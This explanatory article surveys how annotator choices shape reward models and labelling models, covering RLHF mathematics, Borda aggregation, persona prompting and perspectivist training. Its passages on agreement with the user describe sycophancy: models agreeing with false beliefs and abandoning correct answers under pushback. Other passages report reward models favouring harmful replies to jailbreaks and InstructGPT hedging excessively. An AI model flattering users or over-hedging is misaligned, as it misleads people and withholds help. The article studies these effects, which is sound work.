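How evenly annotators share the work also affects bias. Of WebGPT's 56 contractors, the five most active supplied about half the data. If each of those five supplied 10% and the others shared the rest equally, individual biases would average out only as well as those of about 18 equally active people.

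### From a 70–30 split to one reply

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952. It gives each reply a score *r* and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For each labelled pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A. The average loss is then

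−0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P)

which is lowest when P = 0.7. The fitted gap between the scores is therefore ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether the other 30% find A slightly long-winded or deeply insulting, because a choice between two replies doesn't record how much anyone cares.

Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. If π₀(y) is the probability of reply y before this training and π(y) the probability after it, training tries to maximise the average of

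r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β is the weight of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. If A and B were equally likely at first, A ends up (0.7/0.3)^(1/β) times as likely as B. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that is about 4,800 times.

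| Annotators who prefer A | Score gap | A's odds over B, weight 1 | A's odds over B, weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 2.3 | 4,800 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 | 3.5 billion |

With a weight of 1, the chatbot would reproduce the annotators' split, giving A 70% of the time and B 30%. With a weight of 0.1, it would almost never give B. If the annotators were almost evenly split, though, its replies would stay fairly close to even, whereas in the earlier majority-vote example a shift of two percentage points reversed every decision.

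OpenAI used a weight of 0.02 for InstructGPT, which would make the effect far more extreme if training reached this theoretical optimum. Real training stops short of it, and a reward model's scores are only estimates based on other prompts. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the effect and how strongly the penalty weight matters, but it does not predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

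### Pooled preferences as a Borda count

Reward models normally receive no information about who made each choice or why. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context". They prove that when comparisons cover all pairs of replies equally, a reward model that fits the data ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

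Suppose a user asks about the safe dose of a painkiller, and annotators compare a direct answer, an answer with a warning, and a refusal. Sixty per cent of the annotators rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent rank the answer with a warning first, the refusal second, and the direct answer last.

| Reply | Against direct | Against warning | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
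| Direct answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer with a warning | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The answer with a warning gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer the direct answer to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda counts can fail to select such an option. If the developer had left out the refusal, the direct answer would have won 60–40. So the developer's choice of replies can change the winner even when annotators' preferences stay the same.

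Siththaranjan and colleagues also consider a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose mentioning the grants lowers each wealthy student's benefit by 1 point and raises each poorer student's by 20. If 80% of students are wealthy, mentioning the grants has an average benefit of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20, or 3.2 points. But the reply that leaves the grants out is preferred in 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

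Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning avoids this error and ranks replies by average benefit if the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every reply. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the wealthy and poorer students disagree about one reply in particular. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Asking people how strongly they feel would help in the Pell Grant example, but the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

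Hidden context can also come from the instructions. For one widely used dataset, Anthropic had annotators choose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

| Training comparisons | Scored the harmful reply higher | Matched annotators' choices on helpfulness |
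|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

With the combined data, a harmful reply could score high enough for helpfulness to rank above a refusal. The researchers then trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each reply, with a wider range where the labels conflicted. Judging replies by the bottom of that range cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. They tested the reward models on existing replies and did not use the models to train a chatbot.

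### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the annotators' choices.

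Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply annotators preferred, though not always the best. Annotators also favoured truthful replies. Each feature alone changed the chance that an annotator would prefer a reply by at most about six percentage points. But training can magnify a small preference. If 56% of annotators favoured the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies, then under the formula above, a model trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 would be about 11 times as likely to give that reply as the other.

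Annotators may also choose agreeable replies because they can't tell the replies are false. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. In each pair, one reply explained the mistake and the other agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, and for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The researchers had made this test deliberately difficult by picking the most convincing sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts.

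During reinforcement learning against that reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies from an older model, repeated mistakes became less common.

Shapira and colleagues' theory helps to explain such mixed results. Training increases agreement with false beliefs only on prompts where agreeable replies tend to earn high scores. To see how common these prompts are, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.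 A developer who reports only the average across all prompts could miss both effects.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who writes a prompt also judges the replies, because people may reward a reply for sharing their misconception. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI said a model's behaviour had worsened because the company gave short-term preference signals too much weight.

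### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied another way style can pass for quality. They had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, while another group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a model on overall ratings would discourage such refusals more than factual errors.

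The researchers next instructed models to write authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the replies themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the reply sounded confident. They thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68.

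That correlation doesn't show that annotators reward confidence for its own sake, because good answers may also sound more confident. The evidence that the preference reaches trained models is only preliminary. Llama 2, which Meta trained with a lot of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models whose replies received the same quality rating, but the models also differed in many other ways.

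InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward replies that admitted uncertainty. If so, a company's instructions can make a model sound less certain, even though crowdworkers seem to favour confident replies.

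### Political opinions and broader samples

Preference training may also change the opinions a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. Some models trained on human feedback leaned to the left. The models also poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including widowed people and those aged 65 or over. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not solve this.

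The InstructGPT survey can't establish a link between this and the contractors' ages. No contractor in the survey was 65 or older, but there were only 19 responses, and the text used in pretraining may also underrepresent older people. Later research has found political bias in reward models themselves. That research left the source of the bias open, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026).

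Some researchers have tried to collect preferences from many more kinds of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States, and encouraged conversations about controversial subjects. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to study personalised chatbots, participants from 75 countries wrote about their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

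Unlike a simple choice, the slider records how far apart two replies are. In principle, PRISM could therefore distinguish mild annoyance from serious harm in a case like the Pell Grants, although people may use the slider differently from one another. Each rating is also linked to the rater's profile, so researchers can check who disagrees with whom.

PRISM has an average of 20 participants per country, and fewer outside Britain and the United States, so it can't represent most of those countries. Participants also rated replies to their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' ratings could come from what they asked as well as from what they value. If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who judge replies to their own prompts, a reward model trained on these ratings may also learn to favour replies that agree with the user.

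Recruiting more varied annotators may not be enough if the replies they see are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, argues that existing ways of collecting preferences miss some preferences entirely. For example, if all four replies to a question about caring for an elderly parent emphasise personal freedom, someone who puts family duty first can't express that by choosing among them. The researchers designed their dataset to capture a wider range of preferences, though they do not recommend that chatbots satisfy every one.

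### Values from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so annotators' choices are not its only source of values. Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma models tended to favour words about love and relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the Llama and Gemma models before reward-model training.

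They then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With roughly 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, it largely disappeared. But a gap remained between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen, even after 100,000 comparisons.

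This is strong evidence that pretraining can affect a reward model's values, because the annotators' choices were the same for both models. Those choices also mattered, since they moved the two models closer together. However, one-word answers are a narrow test, and we can infer little from them about how the reward models would judge a page of advice.

The evidence on sycophancy is similarly mixed, partly because researchers do not all measure the same thing. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring it and noted that research had not examined whether people perceive the models' replies as sycophantic.

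In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show that two of these behaviours have different origins. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families, taken from different stages of training. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been pretrained moved towards B. These models moved further if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Preference labels can't have caused this, because the models had not yet learned from any.

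The other behaviour was giving up a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every later version gave in more often, even when the researchers compared questions on which the models had been equally certain. That fits the idea that training on human preferences teaches models to give in, but in the Tülu 3 family the problem was worst after fine-tuning on example replies, before the models learned from any comparisons. Preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage.

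People can also pass on a trait through the example replies they write. OpenAI's contractors both wrote examples and ranked replies. Yao and colleagues could not tell which part of the training caused the behaviour. Most of their models were small, and the models answered with a single letter without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

### Annotators' tastes and company policy

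Developers' written policies explain some behaviour that might seem to reflect annotators' taste. InstructGPT's willingness to follow harmful instructions is consistent with OpenAI's decision to put helpfulness first, whatever its contractors would have preferred. Sharma and colleagues report that, for Claude 2's reward model, Anthropic used people's judgements of helpfulness but an AI's judgements of harmlessness. The instructions given to the AI therefore influenced the harmlessness labels more directly than human annotators' views of harm did.

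The two halves of Anthropic's dataset suggest how much the instructions given to annotators can matter. The reward model trained on choices of the more helpful reply favoured the harmful answer to 52.4% of the jailbreaks, compared with 3.7% for the one trained on choices of the more harmless reply. The halves contained different comparisons, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is much larger than the 2.8-point drop in accuracy when OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not in the training data. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that replacing the annotators while keeping the same instructions could leave much of a chatbot's behaviour unchanged.

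## When a language model supplies the labels

Anthropic used a language model to produce the harmlessness labels for Claude 2's reward model, where other companies used people. Researchers and developers now use language models as annotators in three main ways, which differ in how much of the labelling standard is written down.

The simplest way is to have the model label a dataset. The newspaper could send a model each of its 10,000 comments, ask "Is this comment disrespectful?" and train its classifier on the answers. This question doesn't define "disrespectful", so the model relies on the meaning it learned in training. Adding a definition helps, but it can still leave some cases open. A prompt in *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) describes hate speech as attacking or demeaning people based on attributes "like race, religion, gender, etc." Whether "etc." covers someone's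 weight or political party again depends on what the model has learned.

The second way is to have a model compare or score chatbot replies under a rubric or a constitution, a list of written principles. In Anthropic's 2022 version, called constitutional AI, a model chose between pairs of replies according to the principles, and Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices. Whoever writes the principles makes the main value judgement. But a principle that favours the less harmful reply doesn't settle whether refusing to give the safe dose of a painkiller is itself harmful, so many of the hard cases still depend on the model's training.

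Moderation tools such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma work in the third way. A platform puts its policy and a message into the prompt, and the model answers whether the message breaks the policy. The platform can change the rules by editing the prompt, without collecting new labels. Most of the value judgement is then in the prompt. However, both companies first fine-tuned these models on examples labelled under their own safety categories. If the newspaper adds a rule against mocking a councillor's competence, the model may apply an idea of mockery that the editor doesn't share.

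### Whose judgements a model's labels resemble

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with 971 human annotators who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were. All the ratings used five-point scales. The researchers took the probability that a model gave to each point and compared it with the share of a demographic group that had chosen that point:

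similarity = 1 − ¼ (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|)

P₁ is the model's probability for the lowest point, P₂ is its probability for the lowest two points together, and so on. The Qs are the same sums for the group. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means the model and the group put all their probability at opposite ends of the scale.

Without demographic information in the prompt, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Their average similarity was higher to White annotators than to Black annotators, by 0.089 for models that had only been pretrained and by 0.047 for those further trained to follow instructions. The smaller gap is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point on the scale. The models' average similarity to men and to women differed by less than 0.01.

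Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's "distribution" for one text might come from one or two people. Smaller groups could therefore look further from the models just because fewer of their members had rated each text. The researchers also ran comparisons designed to account for this.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found a different skew in content-moderation data. When the researchers built a model's profile from any of three datasets, the profile consistently matched men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa least and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania most. When they used a fourth dataset, the one these annotators had labelled, the closest groups varied between models. So the choice of texts can affect which annotators a model seems to resemble.

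### Asking a model to answer as a particular group

If a model's default answers resemble some people's more than others', an obvious remedy is persona prompting, which means telling the model whose view to give. One prompt in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) tells the model that annotators do not always agree, describes one of them, and asks how that person would rate a post.

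Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether such descriptions helped. On average they had little effect on instruction-trained models, because they moved the models closer to majority groups but further from minority groups. This asymmetry was strongest on offensiveness, and combining two attributes made the harm worse. Models that had only been pretrained did not show the asymmetry, which suggests that instruction training may contribute to it.

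One of their examples is a crude comment hoping that courts will strike down laws that tell women what to do with their bodies. Four women and four men rated how offensive it was:

| | Not at all | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 70B, told to answer as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
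| Llama 70B, no description | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

By the formula above, the description raised the model's similarity to the men from 0.76 to 0.91, but to the women only from 0.64 to 0.67. The women disagreed sharply, while the model put almost all its probability on the mildest end of the scale. Four people are too few to establish what women in general think of the comment, but the example fits earlier findings, which Occhipinti and colleagues cite, that instruction training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. Soft labels taken from such a model would understate how much people disagree, and a newspaper that stored only the model's top answer would lose the disagreement altogether.

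A more capable model did not solve the problem. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive three age groups found a set of texts, and repeated the exercise 20 times. Each method's range of plausible values should have contained the group's true rating about 90% of the time, but did so only 11.7% of the time without a persona and 13.3% with one. Including some examples of people's ratings in the prompt raised this to 53.3%. The persona estimates for people aged 50 and over were off by an average of 28 percentage points.

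Two methods that combined the model's labels with a few human ones reached 95%. The basic idea is to measure the model's error on a sample and subtract it. Suppose a model flags 40% of the newspaper's 10,000 comments. In a random sample of 200, it flags 38% while older readers flag 52%. The corrected estimate for older readers is 40 + (52 − 38), or 54%. This works well for estimating a rate, but it doesn't show which additional comments older readers would have flagged, so it can't correct individual labels in a training file.

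Adding detail to a persona doesn't reliably improve a model's agreement with people. The subtitle of *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) refers to cases where more attributes reduce it. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), giving a model different personality types changed its hate-speech labels, but this doesn't show that real people with those personalities would answer the same way.

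### When may a model replace people?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. The model and at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The researchers then leave out one person at a time and compare how well that person and the model each agree with the remaining people.

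Let ρ_model be the share of items on which the model agrees with the others at least as well as the omitted person does, and ρ_person the share on which the person agrees at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if the data show, with statistical significance, that

ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. After a correction for testing several people at once, the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

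Suppose the newspaper leaves out one of its annotators. On 80 of 100 comments, the model and the annotator agree equally well with the other annotators. The model does better on 8 and the annotator on 12, so ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_person is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2, the model clearly beats the annotator. With an allowance of 0.1, its margin is too small to be significant. A model can therefore pass even if it agrees with the panel slightly less well than every person it would replace. A newspaper with a small budget may reasonably accept this, but the editor should know that the result depended on the size of the allowance.

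Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. The table shows selected results for GPT-4o without worked examples:

| Task | Two people agreed | GPT-4o matched the majority | People it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of climate articles | 79% | 80% | 100% |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 86% | 90% | 90% |
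| Emotional support for queer youth in chatbot replies | 69% | 63% | 75% |
| Relationship between two words | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 66% | 68% | 0% |

GPT-4o passed the word task although it matched the majority only 38% of the time, because people agreed with each other even less. Passing means that a model is about as good as another member of the panel, so a model can pass without being very good. The failure on chatbot conversations matters for preference training, where annotators supply labels by choosing the better reply. But this dataset was small, averaging 82 items per annotator, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. None of the ten tasks measured toxicity or disrespect.

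Results also varied within a task. On emotional support, every model passed on the sensitivity of a reply, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities. In a set of article summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model that also usually gave the top score, passed on that quality, although its scores for the summaries overall had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. The newspaper could pass an unreliable model in the same way, because most of its comments are polite. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

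### A one-sided panel

Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no and other categorical labels, a model that always gives the panel's majority answer gets a perfect score. The test therefore rewards a model for reproducing any bias the majority has.

Suppose 30 of the newspaper's 100 test comments are sarcastic. Its three annotators flag all 30, though most readers would flag none, and everyone agrees about the other 70. A model that labels comments as the annotators do passes easily, but one that labels them as most readers would ties with each annotator on 70 comments and loses on 30. Its ρ_model is therefore 0.70 against a ρ_person of 1.00, and it fails even with the most generous recommended allowance.

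Calderon and colleagues warn that a developer could choose weak annotators to make a model look good, and tell researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. Reporting agreement wouldn't expose the problem here, because the three annotators agreed perfectly. Calderon and colleagues also propose a version of the test that gives more weight to minority opinions. In hate-speech data, they note, the person who spots the offence is often a lone annotator from an underrepresented group. But the adjustment can only help if such a person is on the panel. Before running the test, the newspaper would have to decide whose standard it wanted and recruit those people.

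### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Even a model that agrees with a well-chosen panel may be relying on something other than the trait. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement with people shows that a model is reliable but not that it measures the construct. Pita bases this argument on other researchers' experiments and reports no new data.

Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories that trained sociologists had developed. For ten categories, the best model's errors varied with who was speaking. For example, when it coded parents' low ambitions for their children's education, its errors differed between refugees and hosts and between parents of sons and of daughters. An analyst using its codes could have reported differences between these groups that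 were not in the interviews. A smaller model trained on the sociologists' codes made errors that varied in this way in only one category, so the task was not too hard.

People and models can also share a mistake. Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT and human raters judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the human raters both treated negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Exchanging contact details is an imperfect measure of attraction, but the alternative annotator test would not use it.

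Small changes to a prompt can also change the labels. In one set of texts, a model found appeals to authority 96% more often than people did, but 38% less often than people once the researchers added worked examples to the prompt. Someone who tested only one of these prompts could have concluded that models over-report the trait or that they miss it, depending on the prompt.

As a remedy, Pita proposes splitting a construct into narrow questions, requiring a quotation from the text to support each answer, and combining the answers with an explicit rule. For moral concern about suffering, a model would label separately whether someone suffers, whether that being's welfare is at stake, and whether the writer takes a moral stance towards the suffering. An editor could then see if a model had labelled a dry medical report as moral concern only because it mentioned an injury.

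This resembles how Wallach and colleagues break a definition into patterns that annotators can count, and it would make errors much easier to find. However, Pita leaves the full demonstration to a later paper. The rule's weights are also fitted to human labels, so a bias in those labels could return that way, although an editor could at least inspect the weights.

### When annotators use a model themselves

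Every test described so far needs labels that people made on their own. Some teams instead show annotators a model's suggestion and ask them to correct it. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier papers for the concern that such suggestions shape people's judgements and shift the resulting labels. Suppose annotators working alone would agree with a model on 80% of comments. If seeing the model's answer leads them to accept it in three out of ten cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 86%, and the model appears to have improved.

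Gao and colleagues at the language-learning company Duolingo therefore had annotators judge each sentence before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert later reviewed some of the disagreements between the model and the annotator. This uses the expert's time efficiently, but mistakes made by both the model and the annotator get less attention, and only the random audits were likely to catch them.

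Annotators may also use a model without telling anyone. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reported that workers on Mechanical Turk had begun to do so. In September 2026, 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors had been fired for using AI while helping to train OpenAI's models. The story was based on internal documents and three anonymous contractors. All three said the rules forbade AI, two said people had been fired for using it, and one admitted using it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

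The report is good evidence that the practice exists. It doesn't estimate how many labels were affected, and it doesn't establish whether the contractors let AI choose ratings or only write the accompanying comments. The companies may not know either. According to the documents, AI-detection software is unreliable and reviewers may not use it, so they look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst, which would corrupt the labels even without AI.

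Hidden use of AI would especially undermine the alternative annotator test. If two of three annotators paste in answers from the model being tested, then when the third is left out, the model agrees perfectly with the other two. When either of those two is left out, the model ties with that person on every item, and the allowance turns the tie into a win. The model therefore beats all three annotators, regardless of how good its labels are.

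Some companies want to replace human raters openly. Slashdot, summarising a Wired article, reported in 2025 that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, appeared to be using people's ratings of chatbot replies to train a system to rate replies automatically. Such a system would keep applying those raters' standards after they had left.

### What model annotators do better

The most obvious advantages of using a model are cost and speed. It can label a whole archive without fatigue, and it spares people from reading abuse all day. Models can also be more consistent. Pita cites a study in which GPT, given tweets and a two-sentence prompt, produced repeat labels that matched each other more than trained annotators' labels did, and outperformed crowdworkers by 25%. Crowdworkers in a study by Abercrombie and colleagues, by contrast, often contradicted their own earlier labels.

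A model's consistency reduces noise, but running the same model again mostly repeats its bias. Combining several models might help if their biases differed, but Occhipinti and colleagues found that models from five families leaned towards the same annotators.

The strongest argument for model annotators is that a team can revise its standard and apply the new version to everything. *ALTO* had to ask annotators to relabel earlier items each time the guidelines changed. Duolingo began with about 195,000 sentences, too many for people to relabel them all. Its researchers used GPT-4o to find recurring patterns in the old labels, and language experts turned these into detailed guidelines for judging what a sentence implies about its speaker. The experts decided, for example, that "This is a vegetarian restaurant" does not make the speaker a vegetarian.

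In some languages, the new guidelines greatly changed the labels for whether the speaker was male or female. Old and new labels agreed closely in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9), but little or no better than chance in English and Chinese (kappa below 0.1). The relabelled sentences over-represented those where a model had disagreed with the old labels, so labels across the whole collection probably changed less.

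Written reasons also affected how models labelled. When Gao and colleagues removed them from the prompt, GPT-4.1's F1 score fell for eight of nine traits. The score for whether the speaker eats meat fell from 85.7 to 51.7. The original prompt had split this judgement into two steps, first whether the sentence mentioned a food and then whether that food contained meat. The drop supports splitting a judgement into narrow questions. Part of the gain from including reasons is unsurprising, because people had labelled the test data under the same guidelines. For example, Duolingo counts someone who eats eggs as a meat-eater, which a model would be unlikely to guess.

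Other instructions, such as Chance and Chang's definitions of reclaimed slurs, have had less effect on models' decisions. An editor can therefore only partly predict from a written policy how a model will apply it. To check whether the model follows a rule, the editor can change that rule alone, have the model relabel the same comments and read those whose labels changed. If the newspaper starts allowing mockery of politicians and the model still flags "With respect, you haven't got a clue", the model is not applying the published policy to readers' comments.

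## Training on each annotator's labels instead of the majority's

Even if the newspaper rewrites its policy and has every comment relabelled, its training file will still hold one label per comment and no record of disagreement. Perspectivism is the view that datasets should keep annotators' differing judgements and models should learn from them. It is the main rival to prescriptive annotation, which uses detailed written rules to try to remove disagreement.

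An older method, published by the statisticians Dawid and Skene in 1979, keeps every annotator's answers but assumes that each item has one hidden correct label. It estimates those labels together with each annotator's error rates. This works well for factual questions, such as whether a photo contains a bicycle. But for the comment "With respect, you haven't got a clue", it assumes that either the three annotators who saw an insult or the two who saw ordinary criticism made a mistake. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and found that researchers have gradually moved from treating it as noise to trying to predict it.

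### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep annotators' disagreement is to train on soft labels. For the comment about the councillor, the newspaper would store 0.6, the share of annotators who called it disrespectful, instead of 1. The training loss has the same form as the one for reward models, so it is lowest when the classifier gives the comment a probability of 0.6. With the majority's label, the loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty about a comment that split the annotators 3–2.

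The top-ranked system can change depending on whether systems are scored on their yes-or-no answers or on their predictions of the share of annotators who gave each answer. In EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets, six annotators labelled each tweet. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, report that the team with the best yes-or-no answers came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored predicted shares.

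A soft label records how many annotators disagreed but not which ones. A label of 0.6 from five annotators could mean that the three oldest objected and the two youngest did not, or that the five split for reasons unrelated to age. The difference would matter to the editor of a student newspaper, whose readers are mostly young.

### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. One of their reasons was that majority labels can contradict each other. If three strict annotators judge one comment and three lenient ones judge another with the same offensive phrase, the phrase appears in the training data once as hateful and once as harmless, even if each annotator is consistent.

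They used the same Gab posts as the earlier study of stereotypes. About three of the 18 annotators had labelled each one. Their best model works as follows:

1. A shared encoder, based on BERT, turns a post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. Each annotator has a separate output layer, called a head, that converts those numbers into the probability that this person would call the post hateful.
3. During training, the loss counts only the heads of people who labelled the post. If annotators 2, 7 and 11 labelled it, the other 15 heads learn nothing from it directly, but they benefit from any improvement to the shared encoder.
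4. For a new post, all 18 heads make a prediction, and the majority of those predictions becomes the final label.

In symbols, the loss is

L = Σᵢ Σ_{j ∈ Aᵢ} ℓ(yᵢⱼ, pⱼ(xᵢ))

where Aᵢ is the set of people who labelled post i, yᵢⱼ is annotator j's label, pⱼ(xᵢ) is the prediction of that annotator's head, and ℓ is the usual loss for one label.

The researchers compared this model with one trained on majority labels and with 18 entirely separate models, scoring all three approaches against the majority's labels. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the majority had labelled hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged.

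| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| 18 separate models | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |
| Shared encoder with 18 heads | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |

The separate models probably did worst because each was trained only on the posts its annotator had labelled. They also took 158 minutes to train, compared with 22 for the shared model and 21 for the majority model.

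The shared model gained about two points by raising fewer false alarms, though it also missed more hate speech. It disagreed with the majority-trained model on 1,945 posts and was right on 65.5% of them. Most of these were harmless posts that the majority-trained model had flagged, such as "Are the democrats guilty of treason?" Another 22% of the 1,945 were hateful posts that only the majority-trained model caught. Raising the majority-trained model's threshold would also have reduced its false alarms, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from modelling individuals.

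On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators had labelled emotions in Reddit posts, the shared model beat the majority-trained one on joy and sadness but lost on the other four emotions. Twenty-nine of the annotators had supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels each, and some had never marked a particular emotion, so the model's heads for them had no positive examples of it. When the researchers kept only the other 53 annotators, the shared model won on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

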